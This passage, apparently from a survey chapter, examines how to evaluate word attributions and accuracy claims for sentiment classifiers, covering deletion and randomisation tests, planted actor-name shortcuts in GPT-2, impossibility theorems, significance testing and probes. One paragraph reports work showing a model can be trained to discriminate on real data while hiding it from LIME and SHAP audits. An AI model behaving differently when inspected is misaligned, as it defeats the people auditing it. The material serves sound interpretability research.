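Deletion tests compare an attribution with the model's behaviour. The researcher removes the top-ranked words and measures how far the score or probability of the predicted label falls. This drop is called comprehensiveness. The researcher also measures the drop when only the top-ranked words are kept, which is called sufficiency. A good ranking should produce a large drop when the top-ranked words are removed and a small one when only they remain.

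The toy network classifies "not good" as negative, with a score of −1. Removing "not" raises the score to 2, and keeping only "not" leaves it at −1. Both tests use only the ranking of the words, so every method that ranks "not" first passes them equally well, whether it gives the word −2 or −3. The tests also give erasure an advantage, because erasure runs the removal test on each word. If erasure and the test fill the gap in the same way, no other method can choose a better single word to remove.

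Another measure, infidelity, tests the numbers themselves. For each of many deletions, it adds up the attributions of the removed words, compares the sum with the actual change in score, and squares the error. The average squared errors for "not good" are:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Removing either word | Removing either word or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Integrated gradients | +1 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 |
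| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.33 |

Erasure scores perfectly if the test removes one word at a time, but integrated gradients scores better if the test also removes both words together. Which method seems more faithful therefore depends on which deletions the test includes. Real metrics conflict in the same way. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another.

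The main objection to deletion tests is that they use texts unlike those the classifier learned from. Hooker and colleagues argued that the score may fall because the text has become strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. For example, a classifier trained on full IMDb reviews may be tested on three words left over from a long one. The problem may be smaller on SST-2, whose training set includes phrases, but those phrases are grammatical, unlike a sentence with scattered words missing.

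This weakness can hide what a model does. Slack and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey also cite, showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create. A sentiment classifier could use actors' names in real reviews but ignore them in altered ones, and both methods would then miss the names' influence.

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR, is to retrain the model. The researcher removes the top-ranked words from all the texts, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Because the new model is trained on texts with gaps, the gaps are not unfamiliar to it. But this tests a different model, which can learn to use cues that the original ignored. If most positive reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", removing "superb" may barely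 lower the new model's accuracy, even if the original relied on it completely. ROAR also needs a full training run for every method and every share of words removed.

Filling the gaps with likely words keeps the original classifier and makes the texts more natural. But the result then depends on a second model that supplies the words, which also needs checking.

### Randomising the model

An attribution should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this, which Sarpong and Commey describe. In one, the researcher replaces the trained parameters with random values, either layer by layer or cumulatively. In the other, the researcher trains a model on randomly shuffled labels. Both changes should substantially alter the attributions.

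On image classifiers, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that had produced convincing pictures, failed both. Sarpong and Commey list no results for LIME or KernelSHAP.

Attention fails the randomisation test when only the classification head is randomised. BERT computes all its attention before the head, so randomising the head can change every label without changing any attention map.

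An attribution can pass these tests and still be wrong, since a method that turned the parameters into meaningless numbers would easily pass. Failing on a single text can also be misleading. If we replace the toy model's output weight of 2 with any other number, "not good" still scores −1, because the hidden value is 0. Gradient times input still gives both words 0, which is reasonable because the score has not changed. But the attributions from integrated gradients change, because the weight affects the scores along the path from the baseline. Researchers should therefore run the test on many texts and also check how much the outputs change.

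A quicker test is whether the attributions change with the label being explained. In *Contrast-CAT* (2025), raw attention, attention rollout and a partial form of relevance propagation ranked the tokens in almost the same order for every label. With a two-label classifier, however, signed methods can pass this test automatically. The score for "negative" is the score for "positive" with the sign reversed, so the attributions from integrated gradients and erasure also reverse sign.

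### Planting a shortcut

Another approach is to build a classifier with a known flaw. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, a cue that predicts the label without expressing sentiment. They check that the trained model uses it, then test whether an attribution method finds it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* did this with artificial tokens. According to a summary of the results in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended strongly on the method's settings.

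Eshuijs and colleagues used a more realistic shortcut, actors' names. They took two-sentence excerpts from IMDb reviews and replaced some of the names, matching the actors' gender. A "good" actor appeared only in positive training reviews, and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2 to answer a prompt with "A" for negative or "B" for positive. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name.

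They tested each of about 10,000 reviews with its original name and with each of the planted names. The table shows accuracy in %, averaged over four training runs:

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average (30 for positive reviews and 36 for negative ones). When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the average drop was 72 points, and almost every review with a misleading name was mislabelled. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the planted actor sometimes appeared in reviews with the other label.

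Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching on 200 positive reviews to find out how the name affects the label. They compared runs with the "bad" actor's name to runs with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. Head 2 in layer 11 (counting from 0) had the strongest direct effect on the score, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. The researchers call these "label heads". Head 2 in layer 11 attended more to the planted name than to random names. The feed-forward parts had little direct effect, but they, especially the one in the first layer, supplied much of the information that the label heads used.

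The researchers then patched only this circuit (the first feed-forward part and the label heads) from runs with the "bad" actor into runs with a random name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the name itself, and raised accuracy on negative reviews by 11.4 points, compared with 16.6. The circuit therefore accounts for more than half, but not all, of the effect.

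Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides on a label before processing the whole review, but this seems too strong because the label heads write to the last token, which can attend to the entire review. The model forms the information at the name without the later words, but the heads could in principle combine it with evidence from the rest of the text.

Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), uses this mechanism. It selects the heads with a large effect on the score and gives token i the contribution

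Σ a_i · s_i

The sum runs over the selected heads. a_i is the share of attention that the last token gives to token i, and s_i is the amount the head would add to the score if it attended only to token i. Sun and Lu's one-layer model has the same product of attention and polarity. HTA takes one forward pass, while LIME took 3,000 here.

The comparison used 1,000 positive reviews for each model, each tested once with the planted "bad" actor's name and once with a random name. HTA and LIME were about equally good at scoring planted names higher than random ones, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA separated the two groups of scores by a wider margin relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off for flagging a name as a shortcut.

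HTA had an advantage because its designers based it on how GPT-2 processes these shortcuts. The detection results also don't take into account the signs of the scores, so they don't test whether a method identifies which label a name makes the model more likely to predict.

Switching off the selected heads gave separate evidence that HTA had found something the model uses. The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name fell from 30 to 6 points, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. On negative reviews, however, the "good" actor's name still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

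HTA may work less well when a model uses context properly. The experiments with commas and full stops showed that language models can collect the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation. HTA would then attribute the sentiment to the full stop, although it came from earlier words. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also tested only one kind of planted shortcut.

A planted shortcut also gives only part of the right answer. We know that the actor's name should matter, but not how much credit it or the other words should get in a particular review. Knowing every parameter of the model would not settle this, since we know them all for the toy network and still have to choose whether "good" gets 0 or +1 in "not good".

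### Preferences for certain words and positions

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested attribution methods on texts that contain no information about their labels. In one of their datasets, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance level on new texts.

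For each of 1,000 test texts, they recorded which token a method ranked first. If the methods have no preferences, the top token should be equally likely to appear in any of the 20 positions and to be a full stop or a comma. The table shows how far the results were from this even distribution, using a distance that runs from 0 (no preference) to 1:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
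|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token, whatever it was. Integrated gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions but selected full stops more often than commas. Neither model was better overall. Across the three artificial datasets, attributions tended to depend less on position in ModernBERT and less on token type in BERT.

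Kamp and colleagues conclude that the methods themselves cause these preferences. The differences between methods support this, since all of them were applied to the same models. But a model trained on random labels can still respond to its input even if its accuracy is at chance, and it may really be more sensitive to changes in the first token. If so, the plain gradient would describe the model correctly.

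The deletion tests did not reveal these preferences. On another dataset, which contained different punctuation marks in random order, average comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method. Kamp and colleagues conclude that such tests are unsuitable for models that have failed to learn their task. The averaging may also explain the result. They measured changes in the probability of the assigned label, and because the labels were random, increases and decreases would tend to cancel out even if individual deletions had large effects.

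The researchers also tested a task that the models could learn, detecting whether a text describes cause and effect. They joined three causal sentences in every possible order and checked which sentence contained the top-ranked word. If position had no effect, the top-ranked word should appear equally often in the first, second and third sentences. For BERT, it appeared slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in the corresponding texts without causal sentences. ModernBERT's top-ranked words were spread more evenly overall. Sentiment classifiers could be checked in a similar way, by reordering a review whose sentences make sense in any order and seeing whether the top-ranked word stays the same.

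### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model. Their theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. If there are several baselines, completeness refers to their average score. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.

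Suppose we want to use an attribution to tell whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the score. The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the model, no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Any such rule has a worst-case success rate on models where the score rises and another on models where it falls, and the two add up to at most 100%, which is the total for tossing a coin.

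An example with one input shows why. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also reaches 1 at x = 1. By completeness, the attribution equals the total change in score from the baseline, however the score varies between the two points, so the input receives 1 in both models. But increasing the input slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each input separately.

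The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small region in question, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain constructions such as A and B. Ordinary ReLU networks can meet the second condition. The theorem does not apply if, for example, we already know that the model is linear.

For the toy model's input "not good", integrated gradients gives "good" +1, but the gradient for "good" is 0, which correctly shows that slightly increasing that input would not change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably show the effects of sufficiently small changes, but not of larger ones.

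Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties. The actual result is different, since integrated gradients does satisfy both properties. It limits what we can infer from the attributions. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between desirable properties, for rankings of strongly correlated inputs.)

The theorem also has limits for text because it assumes inputs that can vary continuously. Embeddings can, although a tiny change to an embedding usually does not correspond to any real word. The assumption fails for words that are simply present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, so similar problems may arise when asking whether replacing "good" with "great" would raise the score.

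A worst-case result might matter little for trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked how well attributions could be used to predict whether increasing an input would raise the score, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include text.

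Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a classifier relies on an actor's name, one can run it on the same reviews with different names, as Eshuijs and colleagues did. Such tests can require many runs if the question covers many inputs. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs.

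Arora and colleagues argue that their Matryoshka method avoids the theorem. It learns a ranking, which does not change if all the importance values rise by the same amount, so completeness does not constrain it. It also directly optimises a loss that the researcher chooses, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But avoiding the theorem does not guarantee a correct ranking. The method minimises an average loss over a set of texts, with a particular choice of replacement activations, so its ranking may not fit an individual review.

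### What an attribution report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the score, the units, the baseline, the method's settings and mathematical properties, the checks performed, and the known weaknesses. Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest also stating the exact question that the attribution should answer. For "not good" in the toy network, a report could look like this:

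| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How does each word contribute to the difference from an empty text? |
| Model and score | The five-parameter network; log-odds of "positive", −1 |
| Units and display | Whole words, with signs |
| Baseline | Neither word present; score 0 |
| Method and settings | Integrated gradients, straight path, 100 steps |
| Result | "good" +0.98, "not" −1.96 |
| Numerical error | The sum is −0.98 instead of −1 |
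| Direct check | Removing "not" raises the score by 3; removing "good" changes nothing |
| Known weaknesses | Cannot predict the effect of removing one word; leaves out the output bias term |

A report on a trained classifier should explain what the attribution method puts in place of removed words, how it combines the scores of word pieces, and whether the display leaves out the classification marker or the signs of the scores. For LIME and sampled Shapley values, it should give the number of samples and show how much the results vary between runs. It should also include a randomisation test and at least one test of faithfulness, with a random ranking put through the same faithfulness test for comparison. If the attribution is used to support a claim about a particular cue, such as an actor's name, the report should show what happens to the classifier's score when only that cue in the review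 changes.

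## What does a gain in accuracy say about the mechanism?

On SST-2, Ben-Zaken and colleagues report 93.4% accuracy for a fully fine-tuned BERT-large and 93.2% for one in which they trained only the bias terms and the head. Chance easily produces gaps of 0.2 points, so we can't infer anything from this one about how the two models work. Larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance, but we still can't infer from them what changed inside the model. Two models with the same accuracy can also work quite differently.

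### Two sentences out of 872

*How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2021) also gives 872 validation sentences, but a table in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) gives 873. The smaller number fits better, because one model in the 2021 paper scored 90.83%. That is 792 correct out of 872, and no whole number of correct answers out of 873 gives that score.

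For an accuracy p measured on n sentences, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.93 · 0.07/872) ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 points. If we drew many validation sets of this size from the same source, a model's accuracy would typically vary by about this much. The gap between the two BERT-large models amounts to two sentences.

Since both models label the same sentences, a paired test is more precise than comparing two separate margins of error. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice. It ignores the sentences that both models get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on a sentences and only the second is right on b, then

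χ² = (a − b)²/(a + b)

If the models were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Suppose they disagree on 30 sentences, and the first is right on 16 of them. Then χ² is 4/30 = 0.13. To exceed 3.84, the first model would have to be right on at least 21 of the 30, a gap of 1.4 points in accuracy.

Card and colleagues also calculated how large a real improvement must be for this test to detect it 80% of the time. On SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, it must be about 1.0 point over the best model of 2020, but the improvements researchers claimed averaged 0.57 points. The validation set is less than half as large, so the improvement there must be roughly 1.5 points. Small evaluation sets also inflate published gains when only lucky results pass the threshold.

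These results don't show that the two ways of training BERT-large are equally good. Training only the bias terms could be a full percentage point less accurate, and a test on 872 sentences might not detect the difference.

### Training the same model again

A model's accuracy also depends on the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. In fine-tuning, the seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on SST-2 225 times, once for each combination of 15 sets of starting weights and 15 orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points, and the two factors contributed about equally to the variation.

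The best run reached 95.1%, compared with 92.5% and 93.2% in earlier publications. The researchers attribute the improvement to trying many seeds, but seeds can explain only part of it. With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, the best of 225 runs should be about 0.8 points above the average if the results are roughly normally distributed. The researchers also measured validation accuracy at least 30 times during each run, and picking the best of these measurements probably raised the result further.

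One of Khurana and colleagues' ten runs of ALBERT-large, a BERT variant, scored 90.8%, while the other nine scored between 94.2% and 95.1%. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied runs on other GLUE tasks that failed completely, ending no better than always giving the most common label. In these runs, the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers, so training barely changed those layers. Even successful runs with nearly the same training loss differed noticeably in validation accuracy.

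A seed with a high score does not necessarily produce a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but with unlimited test examples of the same kind, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.21. Most of the variation therefore came from the choice of test examples. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 with unlimited examples, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

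The average accuracy also hides changes in individual labels. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds and found that any two of the resulting models agreed on 98.1% of SST-2 sentences, on average. That leaves about 17 sentences on which they disagree, although each model makes only about 37 errors. (The paper's accuracy of 95.7%, together with the 94.6% of sentences that both models label correctly, implies 20 disagreements instead.)

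A paired test on one run of each method accounts for variation from the choice of sentences but not from the choice of seed, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each. For BERT-large, Ben-Zaken and colleagues report variation between runs of 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is as large as the gap between the methods.

### A rival to the toy network

Even perfect agreement on every label would not show that two models work in the same way. The linear formula 2·x1 − 3·x2 has no hidden unit and no bias terms, but it gives the same labels as the toy network on all four inputs:

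| Text contains | Toy network | Rival | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2 | 2 | positive |
| "not" and "good" | −1 | −1 | negative |
| "not" only | −1 | −3 | negative |
| neither word | 0 | 0 | undecided |

Both networks give "not good" a score of −1, but they compute it differently. In the rival, "good" adds 2 and "not" subtracts 3, whatever else the text contains. With the empty text as baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and erasure all give these two numbers. In the toy network, integrated gradients gives +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", while erasure gives 0 and −3.

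The toy network and the rival can give different labels once the inputs can take other values. Suppose x1 also measured how strong the praise is, with 1.8 for "superb". For "not superb", the toy network computes 2·(1.8 − 2 + 0.5) − 1 = −0.4, which is negative, and the rival computes 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, which is positive. When "not" is present, the toy network gives a positive label only if the praise is stronger than 2, while for the rival the threshold is 1.5. A test set with no praise between 1.5 and 2 would not show the difference in labels, however many texts it contained.

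Comparing scores instead of labels would have distinguished the two networks on the original four texts, because their scores for the text "not" are −1 and −3.

### Shortcuts in ordinary reviews

A classifier can learn a shortcut from planted actors' names, but ordinary review data already contains shortcuts. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything from each text except stop words (very common words such as "and", "of" and "the"), shuffled these words, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Half of the texts in each dataset were positive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

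| Input to BERT | IMDb | Yelp reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 94.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 |
| Shuffled stop words | 68.7 | 77.3 | 60.3 |

Liusie and colleagues treat all of this as spurious, but the word list they used, from the software library NLTK, includes "not", "no", "but" and "too". These words help express sentiment even out of order, so the table overstates how much a classifier could gain from meaningless cues.

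The table also shows only what a model could learn from stop words, which a model trained on full reviews may not learn. When the researchers gave a BERT trained on full IMDb reviews only the shuffled stop words, it labelled 57.7% of the reviews correctly. A transformer of the same design without pretraining reached 60.0%, although it was less accurate than BERT on full reviews (88.2%). On tweets, the labels from the model without pretraining still followed the stop-word pattern of film reviews, while BERT's did so only slightly. The more accurate model thus relied less on this shortcut, but comparing the two models' accuracy on full reviews would not have revealed this.

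### Reviews edited to reverse the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. The editors had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They might raise a rating from 3 to 8 out of 10, or write that something "is supposed to be" fantastic. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which happen to be more common in negative and positive reviews respectively, usually stayed, so they no longer predicted the label in a dataset with both versions.

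The test set has 488 original reviews and 488 edited ones. This table compares BERT with a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies (accuracy in %):

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| The same plus 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Adding the edited reviews to the training data did not change either classifier's accuracy on original reviews. On the edited reviews, the linear classifier improved by 15.3 points and BERT by 5.6. BERT's gain of 27 reviews would be significant under McNemar's test however the errors overlapped. The two BERT models made 57 and 30 errors, so they can disagree on at most 87 reviews, and the test statistic is at least 27²/87, or 8.4. However, the paper does not report how much the results vary between seeds.

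BERT may have improved because it learned to rely more on wording that expresses an opinion, or because it learned the editors' habits. The second explanation is possible because a BERT trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time.

Results on other kinds of text support the first explanation. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half edited versions. The mixed training set slightly lowered accuracy on original IMDb reviews, from 90.2% to 88.5% (a difference of eight reviews), but raised it from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. Someone choosing between the two models by IMDb accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate on the other three kinds of text.

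*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which apply the same idea to testing. According to *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), the IMDb contrast sets consist of test reviews that experts edited to reverse the label. Such pairs allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. Kaushik and colleagues' first BERT model labels 93.2% of original reviews and 88.3% of edited reviews correctly. These two accuracies show only that its score on pairs is between 81.5% and 88.3%.

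A contrast set can distinguish two models only if its edits produce texts that the models label differently. The pair "superb" and "not superb" would separate the toy network from its rival, but "good" and "not good" would not, since both models label those two texts correctly.

### Same training data, different behaviour

The ten ALBERT models of Khurana and colleagues differ only in their seeds, so they show how much models can vary when the data and training procedure are the same. The researchers tested them on the validation set and on CheckList, a collection of small tests for particular abilities. Apart from the failed run, the models varied most on sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I don't think, given the cast, that this is a good film".

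Seeds 1, 4 and 5 handled negation best, but you can't tell that from validation accuracy. Seed 3 has the same accuracy as seed 1 (95.07%), and seeds 2 and 6 have the same accuracy as seed 4 (94.50%).

The models also made different mistakes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.39 for errors on the validation set but only 0.03 for simple negated sentences. It was higher (0.58) on a test about film genres, where all the models made mistakes such as treating "terrifying" as criticism of a horror film.

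A model's accuracy can rise while its handling of negation gets worse. Khurana and colleagues repeated the training with a method that averages the model's parameters from several points in the run. For seed 9, this raised accuracy from 94.15% to 94.61%, which is four more sentences classified correctly, but the model made more errors on both negation tests.

The most extreme differences come from another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports results for 100 BERT models trained on this task. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

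According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on such pairs used sentence structure, while the others behaved as if each sentence were an unordered set of words. Later work by Juneja and others found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so gradually changing the parameters of one kind of model into those of the other raises the loss along the way. These look like two distinct solutions to the task rather than better and worse versions of one solution. It is unknown whether sentiment classifiers divide this sharply, but the ALBERT results show that they can differ in how they treat negation.

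### Does fine-tuning expose knowledge or add it?

Ben-Zaken and colleagues argue that fine-tuning exposes abilities a model acquired in pretraining rather than teaching it new ones. Their evidence is that training fewer than one parameter in a thousand gives nearly the same accuracy as training all of them.

Their results show that BERT can reach this accuracy on SST-2 with its pretrained weights unchanged. But copying bias terms failed in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that full fine-tuning may still change the weights in important ways.

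There is weaker support for inferring that a model learned nothing new because few of its parameters were trained. BERT-base has 101,376 bias terms in its layers, which is few compared with its weights but more than the 67,349 binary labels in SST-2's training set.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues themselves cite evidence against the idea that training a few parameters exposes knowledge learned in pretraining. Frankle and colleagues took image classifiers with random weights and trained only their batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift activations. The networks still reached reasonable accuracy, although they had not been pretrained and so contained no knowledge to expose. A network with random weights already distinguishes between inputs in many arbitrary ways, and training a small set of parameters can select the useful distinctions.

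Other evidence is also ambiguous. Full fine-tuning usually reached almost 100% accuracy on the training examples, and accuracy fell less between training and test examples with bias-only training. This fits the view that bias-only training merely exposes knowledge the model already has, but it would also happen if bias-only training were less able to memorise examples. On SQuAD, a question-answering task, bias-only training scored higher with little data, but full fine-tuning scored higher with more. With enough examples, the model apparently learned something from full fine-tuning that it could not learn by changing only the bias terms.

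Liusie and colleagues' model without pretraining scored 88.2% on IMDb, which is 38.2 points above chance. BERT scored 44.2 points above chance, so a transformer trained only on labelled reviews can achieve about 86% of BERT's gain over chance. The gap between the two models was larger on other texts. BERT reached 82.1% on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 71.2% on tweets, while the model without pretraining reached 73.7% and 59.1%. If pretraining supplies knowledge of sentiment, that knowledge matters most on texts where the training reviews help least.

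A direct test of the argument would be to train only the bias terms and head of a BERT with random weights. Results already exist for a pretrained BERT trained this way, a pretrained BERT trained in full, and a random BERT trained in full, though on different datasets. If the random BERT came close to 88% on IMDb with only its biases and head trained, success with few parameters would be weak evidence about pretraining. If it stayed near 50%, the case that fine-tuning exposes what the model learned in pretraining would be much stronger. Repeating the comparison on negation tests would matter as much, since a classifier can do well on IMDb by counting words, as Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifier did with 87.8%.

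### What a successful probe leaves open

Even if a probe can predict sentiment from a layer with 90% accuracy, the model may not use the information that the probe uses. Suppose we give the toy network a second hidden unit that copies x1 and has an outgoing weight of 0. A probe on the two hidden values can now detect "good" in every text, including "not good", but changing the new unit's value doesn't change any score.

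Before asking whether a model uses the information, researchers have to rule out that the probe learned the task by itself. High accuracy on the probe's training texts can't rule this out. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, and a linear probe with a bias term can perfectly separate up to 769 of them under any labelling, even a random one, unless the vectors are arranged in an unusually regular way.

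Testing on new texts solves this problem, but a probe that predicts the polarity of single words from their vectors could still succeed by memorising that the vector for "superb" is positive and the vector for "dull" is negative, because the same words appear in the new texts.

A control task measures how accurate a probe can be just by memorising words. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95% on polarity and 93% on the random labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the vectors encode sentiment. If it scores only 60% on the random labels, the vectors probably make polarity easy to read. For the sentiment of whole texts, it is useful to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which shows how much the probe can learn from the words alone,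 without the network's training.

A probe that passes these checks still shows only that the information is available. Removing it tests whether the model depends on it, but removal may also damage other information that shares the same direction, which makes the model seem to depend on sentiment more than it does. The test can also understate the dependence. If the network holds a second copy, as in the toy network with two identical hidden units, removing one may change no labels even though the model uses both.

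Swapping a positive and a negative review's values along the direction is more informative than removing those values. If the model uses the information, the swap should move each review's score towards the other's, and by more than an equally large change in a random direction does. Neither review should be among those used to find the direction.

### GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning

The third inference is that a large gain in accuracy shows a change in what the model represents. An informal online experiment tested the small GPT-2 on 200 IMDb test reviews. Its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 96.0% after two passes of next-token training on a set of labelled reviews. The author concluded that fine-tuning had reorganised how GPT-2 represents sentiment.

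The original model may have done no worse than chance, although the author was surprised that its accuracy was below 50%. With 200 balanced reviews, guessing has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the model's 45.5% is only 1.3 standard errors below 50%. Random guessing would land at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 23% of the time. The improvement is far too large to be chance, since the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuned model's accuracy is about 92%.

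A model can score 50% and still represent sentiment well. If it ranks "positive" above "negative" after every review, it gets half of them right whatever its activations contain. Fine-tuning can correct this and teach the model which words to answer with. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in the same GPT-2 without any fine-tuning, so at least part of the 50-point gain probably came from connecting sentiment information already in the model to its answer.

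The measurements inside the model don't settle the matter:

- **Distance between averages.** The distance between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews increased with depth and with fine-tuning. But GPT-2's vectors tend to get longer in later layers, and doubling every vector doubles this distance without making the two groups easier to separate. Even a random split gives a distance above zero. With 100 reviews in each group and 768 independent dimensions, it would be about 3.9 times the standard deviation of a single dimension. The distance therefore needs to be compared with the spread within each group.
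- **Reading early layers.** The author fed each layer's activations into the original model's output step and found almost no sentiment in the early layers. That step is designed for the last layer's vectors, so it may fail to read information that a probe would find.
- **Replacing one layer.** Copying a single fine-tuned layer into the original model raised accuracy to 63% at best, for layer 7. This is probably a real effect, but it is a long way from 96%. The changes in several layers seem to work together, so the result does not locate sentiment in layer 7.
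- **Suppressed words.** The author also claimed that fine-tuning suppressed words unrelated to sentiment. Yet the average log-probability of such words rose from −16.2 to −15.4, which makes them about twice as likely. What did suffer was the prediction of neutral text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 161 to 49,802, about as bad as choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

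A better test would first measure the original model's accuracy with its parameters unchanged. It would score each review by the model's log-odds of "positive" against "negative", and choose the cut-off on training reviews to correct for any general preference for one word. Using all 25,000 test reviews would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 percentage points.

A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels, would learn the format of the answers but not which reviews are positive. If it were nearly as accurate as the model trained on correct labels once its cut-off was adjusted, GPT-2 would mainly have learned how to answer from fine-tuning. If it were still much less accurate, the model trained on correct labels would have learned something about sentiment, or at least about how to use what it already represents. Swapping the sentiment direction in both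 models could help distinguish these two possibilities.
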